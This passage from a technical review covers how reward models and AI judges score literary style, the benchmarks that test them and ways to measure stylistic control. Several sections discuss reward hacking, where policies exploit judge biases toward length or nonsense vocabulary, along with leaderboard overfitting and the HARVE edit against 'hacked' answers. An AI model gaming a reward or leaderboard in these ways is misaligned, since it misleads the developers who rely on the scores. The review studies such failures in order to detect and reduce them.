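The fine-tuned models learned from examples alone, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They used GPT-4o to describe the content of each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to reproduce the original passages from these descriptions. They left out the passages that the models would be asked to write in the test.

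With both groups of readers combined, 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models beat the human writers more than half the time on fidelity, and 28 did so on quality. The AI-text detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost $81 for the median author. Models trained on more text did not do noticeably better, at least within the range tested.

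For a developer who wants fidelity to a named author and has that author's books, SFT is therefore the baseline that a reward has to beat. The experiment included no model trained with a reward, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better. It also included no model fine-tuned on a mixture of good books, so it can't show whether quality improved because of the particular author or just because the model moved away from the usual chatbot style. Fine-tuning did not raise the model's win rate on quality for 6 of the 30 authors.

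The comparison with human writers also needs some care, because the fine-tuned model had learned from everything an author had published, whereas the writers worked from 20 passages and whatever they already knew. Each model also contributed only one excerpt, so readers could not tell whether it kept reusing the same few tricks. This could matter because SFT accounted for most of the lost variety in Zhang and colleagues' measurements of Tülu 3.

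Examples of the desired style don't always exist. For instance, there is no established collection of emails that read slightly more like stories.

### Votes for length and formatting

Public votes are much more plentiful than expert judgements. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Long answers with headings and bullet points tend to do well, which could be because they are more thorough or just look that way.

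LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site tried to separate these effects. Its method, called style control, adds features of the answers to the formula as covariates:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here θ is the strength of each model and z is a list of differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the weights γ together. For length, the difference is divided by the sum, so that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but for very little between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the differences to make the weights comparable:

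| | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other features. Adding it to the regression cuts the weight on lists by almost three quarters, so much of readers' apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers. A length weight of 0.249 means that one extra unit of normalised length raises an even chance of winning to 56%. The effect on a vote is small, but a policy trained on the same scores with beta at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 12.

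With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time, the last of which isn't a property of the text.

A developer could apply the same method to a reward model by including a length term when fitting it to the votes and leaving the term out when scoring the policy. This would remove the direct incentive to write longer answers, but it might also remove some of the reward for qualities that improve an answer and make it longer. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and more correct. A randomised experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of such qualities by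 showing different readers longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

The method has a more basic limitation for literary prose, because someone must decide which features shouldn't affect the reward. This is easy for bullet points in a short story but harder for similes, since a reader may rightly choose a story because of them. Subtracting the effect of every measurable stylistic feature would leave a reward for whatever isn't style, which is useful for ranking chatbots on substance but is the opposite of what a style reward should measure.

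Developers have already optimised for these votes. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that had competed on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to the site's data allowed companies to overfit to its leaderboard. Reward models may depend on similar shortcuts, since *Beyond Correctness* found them only 52.7% accurate in a 2025 test on pairs of texts matched for length and correctness.

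### Relying on trained experts

One response to this disagreement is to ask only people who know about writing. Experts agree with each other more, give more specific reasons and are less easily pleased by smooth prose, but they are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid them $75 for ten judgements of quality. At that rate, one judgement each for 5,000 pairs would cost $37,500, and for 200,000 pairs, the size of the dataset Liao and colleagues used, $1.5 million.

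General readers, however, save less money than their low rate suggests. Haverals and Martin paid $4.50 for seven comparisons, or about 64 cents each, a twelfth of the expert rate. But agreement was much lower among general readers (kappa 0.08) than among experts (0.41). Under the standard formula for averaging raters, about eight general readers are needed to match the consistency of one expert, at a total of roughly $5 per comparison against $7.50 for the expert. This estimate is rough because it combines prices and agreement from different studies, but it suggests that a developer should choose between the groups mainly by whose taste the model is meant to serve.

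Expert preferences may also be easier to write down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real-world verdicts on 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on Reddit stories, magazine selections and literary awards. They tried to predict the verdicts with programs, then with programs and written criteria, and finally with a model trained on the texts and verdicts. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing, humour and peer review. Across all the fields, community votes were the hardest to put into words and expert selections the easiest.

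If this holds for fiction in particular, a developer who wants to please editors can get further with a rubric than one who wants to please a crowd. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge. They tried to remove influences unrelated to merit, such as the time of day a story was posted, but a trained model might still exploit others they missed. They also found that giving written criteria more weight in a preference model made it lose more of the preference that the criteria didn't cover.

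Expert judgements aren't neutral either. The 28 writers in the fine-tuning study were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and came mostly from a few programmes with a shared idea of good prose. They also wrote the human excerpts, though none judged their own. Some of their agreement may come from that common training, and a reward learned from their judgements would teach a model to write for an MFA workshop. That may suit a literary magazine, but a publisher of thrillers would need different experts.

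### Learning a reward for each reader

The other reply is to stop averaging and learn what each reader likes. With a personal reward, ornate prose can score high for a reader who loves it and low for one who hates it. But it is hard to get enough data from each reader. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. Participants in the Queneau study took about 2.4 minutes per comparison, so one reader would need around 80 hours to judge 2,000 pairs.

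Marco and colleagues got around this by describing each story with only 17 numbers, which lets a simple classifier learn from very few ratings. A creative writing student who rated 13 stories supplied up to 78 pairs, although these are far from independent because they reuse the same 13 stories. Such a model is useful for describing a reader's taste but would be dangerous as a reward, because a policy could score well by varying its sentence lengths and adding subordinate clauses, whether or not the result made sense.

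Other systems use what a person has already written. *PersRM-R1* (2025) builds a personal reward model from samples of a user's writing, and uses GPT-4o instead of human judges to check the stylistic similarity in its training data. *PrefReward* (2026) uses a person's past reviews to guide the writing of new ones. It generates ten candidates and uses the personal reward to choose among them. Because this doesn't change the policy's weights, the policy has little room to exploit errors in the reward. *PrefReward* evaluates the result by word overlap with a reference text.

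These methods suit users who want an assistant to write in their voice. They are much less suitable for learning what someone wants to read, because a person who writes blunt two-line reviews may well love long Victorian novels. Neither word overlap nor a judge that compares the output with the user's own prose can detect this mismatch between how users write and what they like to read.

A compromise is to learn one reward for each group of readers with similar tastes and use a new reader's first few choices to decide which one applies. Two hundred readers who each judge 20 pairs supply 4,000 pairs, which is enough to start training a reward model for two groups. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 doesn't show whether such groups exist, because kappa would be low whether readers had stable but different tastes or chose almost at random. To find out which is true, a study would have to show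 the same readers the same pairs again some weeks later and check whether they make the same choices.

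## Tests of reward models and AI judges on literary prose

Before training starts, a developer can quickly check how well a reward model predicts the preferences of the intended readers. The developer sets aside pairs of texts that those readers have already judged, scores both texts in each pair, and counts how often the readers' choice gets the higher score, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a widely used test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. They do much worse on creative prose, although how much worse depends on the test.

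This percentage doesn't show whether a scorer's mistakes have anything in common, which matters a great deal for training. Random mistakes mostly slow the policy's learning, but if the mistakes all go in the same direction, such as favoring the more ornate of two texts, the policy can learn that preference. Two scorers that both agree with readers 70% of the time can therefore have very different effects when used as rewards.

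### Pairs chosen by trained annotators

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. Two creative writing instructors drafted briefs in 51 categories, from poetry and martial-arts fiction to eulogies and product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

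Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. The preferred English texts average 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so the pairs generally differ clearly in quality.

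The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scorer agreed with the annotators. The scalar reward models output a number with no written reasoning.

| Scorer | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
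| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | AI judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenAI o3 (high effort) | AI judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The scalar models average 52.7%. The fourteen AI judges average 53.9%, and the table lists the best and worst of them. The paper contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is one model's score in one language. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and the larger of them did no better in English than RM-Mistral, which writes no reasoning.

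The paper concludes that a good model of literary preference may need to reason before it scores. Its results with AI judges count against this, since judges with built-in reasoning were no more accurate than the others (correlation 0.08). RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B seems to do something right, if its score holds up, but one success out of three isn't enough to tell what that is. The paper's discussion also gives 62.5% as the best accuracy of any reward model across both languages, which contradicts the paper's table.

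The scalar reward model results also have two problems. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so it was unlikely to do well on poetry. Its English scores also match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models and may be a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall result, because excluding AceMath raises the scalar average only to 53.6%.

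Individual scorers can perform better or worse than chance even when their average accuracy is near 50%. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would rarely score more than three points from 50%, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% in English reflects some real agreement with the annotators. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on 600 Chinese pairs, agreeing with the annotators less often than random guessing would. Using its judgments as a reward would be worse than using noise, because they would push a policy away from what these annotators like.

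The benchmark can't show how well a scorer judges poems or scripts in particular, because it seems to have too few pairs in those genres. The paper emphasizes how widely accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath gets 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has about 11 pairs and that the two models got 2 and 9 of them right. English scriptwriting seems to have 23 pairs. Thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50% on those scripts, but they were all judging the same few pairs.

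Length is a bigger problem. The paper describes its pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long preferred texts accounts for much of the gap. A scorer that favoured longer texts might therefore do better than chance. Without that scorer's accuracy for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 81.8% reflects literary judgement.

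### Pairs from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its verdicts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. An earlier story can collect more votes because it has had more time, so the researchers kept a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.

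That left a length bias, since 65% of the winners were longer than the stories they beat. They sorted the pairs by difference in length and discarded some until longer and shorter winners were balanced. The final dataset had 43,827 training pairs of stories from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs of newer stories, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

Ten untrained AI judges agreed with the votes between 58% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of the time. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because AI judges tend to favour the story in a particular position. The researchers also tried several prompts for each family of judges and kept the one that worked best on 500 training pairs. Some prompts asked which story was better written, while others asked which would get more votes on Reddit.

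Training on the forum's own pairs helped. A scalar reward model built on Llama 8B reached 78% accuracy, and a generative one that only had to output "A" or "B" did almost as well. Accuracy fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to write out its reasons first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1. *Beyond Correctness*, by contrast, recommends having the model reason before it judges. The results may differ because of how the models learned to reason about prose, since copying another model's explanations may teach little about why readers voted as they did. Neither study tests this explanation separately, so a developer has no good reason yet to add written reasoning to a literary scorer without testing it.

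The researchers read 50 pairs of stories to see what won votes. Winners often had a twist or a good joke, while losers tended to feel dry or confusing. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into a small number of features that can be given labels. A simple model with 32 such features predicted 61% of the verdicts. Introspection, self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour, and long stretches of world-building counted against it.

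Sustained first-person narration had the largest negative weight, even though a protagonist's inner thoughts had a positive one. The features overlap, so their individual weights are not reliable guides to taste. Still, a reward model trained on these votes learns what r/WritingPrompts readers enjoy, so a novelist who wanted a slow, quiet chapter would have little reason to trust its score.

### Why the same judges do well on one test and badly on the other

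The gap between the benchmarks is not just a matter of which models each team tested. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini appear in both, with these accuracies in English:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, all genres | WritingPreferenceBench, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 55.5% |

Limiting the comparison to fiction doesn't close the gap, and for DeepSeek-R1 it widens it. The tests must differ in something other than genre.

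One difference between the benchmarks is who wrote the texts. LitBench uses stories by people, and even popular amateur fiction varies enormously in skill and ambition. WritingPreferenceBench compares texts by language models, after screening out obvious failures. A judge that can tell a gripping story from a muddled one may find little to distinguish two texts that are both fluent and somewhat alike.

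The verdicts also come from different people. Trained annotators applied a written standard, which told them to mark down grandiose statements and ornate sentences that get in the way of reading. An AI judge that favors ornate prose would systematically disagree with them, which might be why DeepSeek-R1 scored below chance on fiction. Reddit users followed no standard, and their votes also reflect an author's reputation and the hour of posting, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. These influences should make the votes harder to predict because they leave little trace in the text. A forum's taste for jokes and twists should make prediction easier, since a judge can find those in the text.

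Differences between the prompts may explain some of the rest. The judges in WritingPreferenceBench had to choose on creativity, style and emotional resonance, while LitBench's were given prompts selected for how well they predicted Reddit votes. Language models are also trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so a judge could do well on LitBench by predicting what is popular there, which is useful for some purposes but isn't literary judgement.

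In training, a scorer sees only text written by the policy, so WritingPreferenceBench is closer to training conditions because its texts are machine-written. LitBench includes a smaller experiment that is closer still. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with their best reward model, and showed people the top and bottom story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair, and they chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

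This is a steep drop from 78%, especially since each pair set the top of a ranking against the bottom. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 56.4% corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a point between the best and worst of 64 stories. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a vote total pools many readers, while this experiment counted individual choices. In the study of literary excerpts by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, two general readers agreed on the same pair about 55% of the time. If readers disagree as much here, even a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match individual choices at most about two thirds of the time. The reward model's ranking carries some information about what people like in machine-written stories, but a policy's stories could rise a long way in that ranking before many readers noticed an improvement.

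The same reward model also did poorly on five outside sets of preferences, which largely compared edited drafts or machine-written texts. Its accuracy was 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. A developer who plans to train on literary preferences should therefore collect at least a few hundred judgements of the policy's own drafts, in the genre it will write, before relying on a published accuracy figure.

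### Nonsense that scores well

A judge that is accurate on ordinary pairs may still misjudge texts that no person would write, and a policy may start to produce such texts during training. Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich tested OpenAI's models on texts of this kind, according to an AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He started with three plain sentences in which a man walks along a rainy street and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten.

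Heilig repeated the test many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. He found that they consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions, which contains the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", got a high rating. Adding nonsense to an argument could also shift its evaluation in either direction.

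The work had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it in 2026. AFP's account gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and all the models came from one company. Contamination is also possible. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, a later model could pass on the published phrases and still fail on new ones of the same kind.

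Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved in the research, agreed that the effect could bypass a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. This is a fair reply to the claim that models are uniquely easy to fool, and asking readers to rate the same sentences could test it.

It is less reassuring when a judge's scores are used as rewards. A reader who overrates one obscure sentence does limited harm, but the same judge may score a policy's outputs millions of times, and the policy learns from whatever scores well. A policy that starts from sensible prose will rarely produce such text by chance. It could still move toward it gradually if each slightly stranger image scored slightly higher than the last, which is roughly the sequence that Heilig constructed by hand.

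An experiment in *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) seems at first to contradict him, because it suggests that fancy words have little effect on reasoning models' ratings. Moëll damaged texts in different ways and had the models rate the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered ratings by only 0.41 points on average, with a spread of 0.46. Damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 points, and damaging the voice by 2.3.

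But removing rare words from a well-made text is different from adding them to a text with little else in it. Three flat sentences about a man in the rain have little structure or voice, so a judge may be responding mostly to vocabulary. The policy may write drafts of either kind, and a developer can easily check how the judge handles each by running both tests before using it. Reading the judge's explanations is not enough, because Moëll also found that the models' stated reasons and scores do not always agree.

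### Probes for length, formatting and style

In a more controlled test, called a probe, the tester changes one feature of a text, such as its length or the number of bullet points, and checks whether the score changes. Haverals and Martin found that AI judges failed such a test because their scores changed with the authorship label. Reward models trained on public votes probably inherit the voters' preference for longer texts.

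LitBench provides the best evidence of length bias in a scorer of fiction. To check whether its filtering was worthwhile, LitBench trained small reward models on looser versions of the data. One version had 1.03 million pairs, over twenty times as many as the final set, but no correction for length. The model trained on it levelled off at 70% accuracy on the balanced test and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. This bias is expected, because the longer story is the right choice in 65% of the raw pairs. A model trained without the correction for posting time did worse, levelling off at 65% accuracy.

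*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, includes ready-made probes for several biases. The table shows the results for two widely used models as Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by its standard deviation. A positive value means the model scores the biased version higher on average.

| Feature added | Pairs tested | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B |
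|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Confident tone | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Flattery or agreement | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

Each of these effect sizes is based on only two or three pairs. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large, but with so few pairs, d can be many times that size just because the results happen to be close together. If two probes lower the score by 1.0 and 1.2 points, the average drop is 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.14, and d is −7.8. If they lower it by 1 and 3 points, the average drop is larger, but d is only −1.4. Nadaf warns that the samples are too small for firm claims and suggests 10 to 30 times as many pairs.

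The library can also measure bias by changing a reward model's internal state. It finds the direction that separates, say, wordy texts from terse ones, pushes the state along that direction and records the change in reward. For Skywork, a push towards wordiness raised the reward, although longer texts scored lower in the length probe. Pushes towards confidence and towards hedging, which are supposed to be opposites, both raised it by similar amounts. The directions probably share some general quality that Skywork rewards, so the evidence doesn't settle whether it favours long or confident prose. If larger samples confirm that Skywork and ArmoRM differ on formatting, developers will need to probe the particular reward model they use rather than rely on a general list of biases.

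### Removing a bias by editing the reward model

The obvious way to fix a bias found in testing is to retrain the scorer on pairs that correct it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that takes fewer resources and changes only the last step of a scalar reward model. Before that step, the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. The last step computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, and the list of weights, w, is called the reward head.

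The method needs pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, which is about as long but has a deliberate flaw, such as a fake citation or a missing caveat. The researchers pick out the pairs where the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked answer, subtract the good answer's h from the hacked answer's, and average the results. This gives a direction along which the model is fooled. They repeat this for the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst, and then subtract from w the part that lies along these directions:

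$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here P projects w onto the space that the directions span, and alpha sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the head had two weights, 4 for sound reasoning and 3 for a confident tone, and the hacking direction were pure tone. With alpha at 1, the weights become 4 and 0, so tone no longer counts. With alpha at 1.25, they become 4 and −0.75, so a confident tone lowers the score. The researchers chose alpha separately for each of eight reward models. Their values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models penalise the hacking directions instead of ignoring them.

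The RewardHackBench test set has 1,203 pairs, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance and the rest are general requests. Before editing, the eight models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the pairs, with some severe lapses. For example, one model chose an answer with its proper caveats over the same answer without them only 21% of the time.

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the flaws that the edit targeted. Their results table shows a slightly larger gain, from 62% to 86%. Either gain is substantial for an edit that needs no retraining and uses roughly twenty training pairs for each kind of flaw. Fine-tuning on the same pairs reached at most about 70% on average.

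The benefit mostly did not extend to other flaws. The paper states that accuracy on them improved for all eight models, but its table shows a drop for three. The benchmark comes closest to testing style in a group of pairs where polished writing hides a mistake, and average accuracy there went from 80% to 79%. The researchers had kept those pairs for testing and derived no direction from them, so this shows only that removing a model's bias toward answers with missing caveats doesn't also remove a bias toward polish.

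To apply this method to literary prose, a developer could collect pairs of openings that differ only in a bad metaphor, such as a whispering sea, keep the pairs where the reward model wrongly prefers the metaphor, and remove from the model the direction that separates the two versions. But a direction learned from bad metaphors may also contain much of what the model uses to recognize good ones. In the legal and policy pairs, the hacking directions overlapped with a general direction for elaborate presentation, with an average cosine of 0.40 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Legal writing loses little if the model stops rewarding elaborate prose, but fiction might lose the quality that the reward was meant to encourage. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of the edited models, so it is unknown whether a policy would write better or just exploit another flaw in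 the reward model.

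## How control over style is measured

A scorer can do well in every test before training and still produce a policy that writes badly, so a developer also has to test the trained policy's writing. For stylistic control, the developer has to check five things: whether the text has the requested style, whether it has that style to the requested degree, whether the content is intact, whether the writing is still good, and whether the policy's writing is unchanged when nobody requested the style. An overall quality score doesn't separate the first four and can't measure the fifth.

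### Five tests on one paragraph

Suppose a user wants a plainer version of this paragraph, with about half as many adjectives:

> The last ferry slid into the grey, silent harbour at nine. Forty weary passengers came down the steep ramp, their pale faces turned from the bitter wind. Nobody had told them that the small hotel had burned down.

The policy returns:

> The ferry reached the harbour at nine. Forty passengers came down the ramp with their faces turned from the wind. Nobody had told them that the hotel had closed.

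The table gives a test for each question, with invented results for the last two.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style reached? | Adjectives before and after | 8, then 0 |
| Right degree? | Adjectives removed, divided by the number the user wanted removed | 8 / 4 = 2 |
| Content intact? | Facts kept, from a list made in advance | 5 of 7 |
| Still good? | Readers who prefer the rewrite, without knowing which it is | 11 of 20 |
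| No leakage? | Adjectives per 100 words in unrelated stories and emails | 7 before training, 5 after |

The rewrite is plainer by this measure, although plainness involves more than adjectives. A tester could also measure sentence length, which falls from about 13 words to 10. If a program can't count the property, as with "more like a story", readers or an AI judge can pick the version that has more of it. They should judge only that property, not which version they prefer.

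A ratio of 2 means the policy changed the style twice as much as the user wanted. A reward that rises with every adjective removed is likely to cause this, because it keeps rising after the policy has removed as many as the user wanted. Users rarely give a number, but a tester can check whether the policy controls the degree of change by requesting slightly, moderately and much plainer versions of the same paragraph. The number of adjectives should fall in that order, with clear gaps between the three versions.

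The result of the content test depends on who writes the list of facts. This list has seven: the ferry was the last, it arrived at nine, there were forty passengers, they came down a ramp, they faced away from the wind, nobody had warned them, and the hotel had burned down. The rewrite omits that the ferry was the last and changes the fact about the hotel. "Last" and "weary" are both adjectives, but the list treats "weary" as style and "last" as content because the passengers' trouble depends on there being no other ferry. Another tester might reasonably include the passengers' tiredness.

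Many researchers instead use semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished Reddit posts and scientific papers, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and polished versions were above 0.95. This suggests that the texts stayed on topic, but it is weaker evidence that they kept their details, since changing "burned down" to "closed" would probably barely affect the score.

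If eleven out of twenty readers prefer a rewrite, the true share who prefer it could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, so the result can't rule out a loss of quality. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error would shrink to about five percentage points either way. Readers also need enough time. Surge AI, which runs a writing leaderboard judged by expert writers, describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, and argues that people who vote after a few seconds miss such errors.

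A tester can't detect leakage from a single text, and so has to give the policy and the model it started from the same prompts, none of which requests plain prose, and compare the results. Some prompts should request ornate prose, to check that the policy can still write it. The tester needs the starting model because ordinary models already change style without being told to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models making "minimal edits" to essays used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. A tester who compared a policy's edits only with human ones might wrongly attribute to the reward a tendency the model had from the start.

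Averaging the five results would be a mistake, because a policy that returned the paragraph unchanged would score perfectly on content and lose nothing on quality or leakage without doing what the user wanted.

### What the writing benchmarks cover

Paech's EQ-Bench includes a widely used test of short fiction. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the test's third version, a model writes three responses to each of 32 prompts. The prompts target things models do badly, such as humour, romance, physical space and unusual narrators. On the previous version, the judge's scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

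According to the guide, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4, which first scores each story against a rubric to give the model being tested a provisional rating. The judge then compares the stories with those of similarly rated models on nine criteria and marks the size of each win with one to five plus signs. Three of the criteria penalise clichés, showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor, and another is whether the writer followed the prompt.

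The results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. Ordinary Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. These conversions don't apply to EQ-Bench's leaderboard, because EQ-Bench weights wins by their margin and fixes two models' ratings, DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and Ministral 3B at 200.

Pairwise comparison separates strong models better than a rubric score, but a model's rating depends on the other models in the comparison, so it can change when new models join even if the stories stay the same. The Lech Mazur writing benchmark, in which models must work ten assigned elements into a story, switched from scores out of ten to pairwise ratings. Epoch AI could not combine the two on its *Lech Mazur Writing* page, so it froze its data at the last leaderboard that used the old scores, from August 2025.

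EQ-Bench also publishes three counts: repetition, the share of words with three or more syllables, and "slop", meaning words and phrases that models overuse. These describe style, but there is no requested level to compare them with. To keep length from being an advantage, the benchmark cuts each story to 4,000 characters (roughly 700 words), which also hides the endings of longer stories from the judge. The benchmark does not correct for the possibility that the judge prefers its own writing.

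EQ-Bench Longform scores longer stories on six strengths, such as nuanced characters and a compelling plot, and six faults, such as weak dialogue and purple prose. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used this rubric with its own prompts and weighted the 12 dimensions equally instead of using the official formula. It also used GPT-5.4 to score the short-fiction test. EQ-Bench scores in research papers may therefore not be comparable with the public leaderboard or with each other.

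*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these benchmarks that tests for requested styles directly. It contains 1,239 writing tasks in 100 areas, from legal opinions to fiction, and 395 of them specify a style, such as a friendly and simple tone that children can understand. A language model writes five criteria for each task, and a judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each. Wu and colleagues report 83% agreement with people, compared with 65% and 59% for two sets of fixed criteria.

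Wu and colleagues also report separate scores for the criteria that concern style. GPT-4o averaged 8.3 on tasks with a style requirement but 8.7 on the style criteria alone. It is unclear whether models follow style instructions better than they write or the judge is more lenient about style. The judge is a small fine-tuned model, and Wu and colleagues state that they capped its input at 2,048 tokens, although responses could run to 16,000. If that is accurate, the judge did not receive most of the text of the longest responses.

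LongBench-Write uses 120 tasks to test whether a model can write well at a requested length. It scores quality, based on dimensions such as relevance, accuracy, coherence and clarity. It scores length separately, then multiplies the two scores as percentages, so a model with 98.4 for quality and 84.7 for length gets 83.3 overall.

| | Style reached | Degree | Content kept | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
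| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Only as part of following the prompt | No | No | Yes | No |
| EQ-Bench Longform | Only as part of following the prompt | No | No | Yes | No |
| WritingBench | Yes, on 395 tasks | Mainly for length | Where the task supplies source material | Yes | No |
| LongBench-Write | No | For length | No | Yes | No |

Each benchmark scores responses to its own prompts, so none of them measures leakage as it stands. But a developer who has trained a policy to write plainly could take EQ-Bench's prompts, which don't mention plainness, and count the adjectives in the stories the policy writes from them before and after training.

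### Counting grammar and vocabulary

Stylometry measures style by counting features of the text. Much of the work on language models uses a list of about 67 features from the linguist Douglas Biber, including pronouns, contractions and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "arrival"). A program calculates how often each feature occurs. Biber also grouped the features into a smaller number of dimensions, based on which features' frequencies tend to rise and fall together.

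In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave six models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). A classifier using 66 of Biber's features correctly identified a text's writer, either a person or one of the six models, 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Models tuned to follow instructions used present participial clauses, as in "Smiling, she closed the door", two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

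Some of the difference between two texts is ordinary variation, since a novelist's next page also differs from the last one. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by dividing the model's average difference by a figure from human writing:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{mean}(\text{model passage} - \text{human passage})}{\text{standard error}(\text{next human passage} - \text{human passage})}$$

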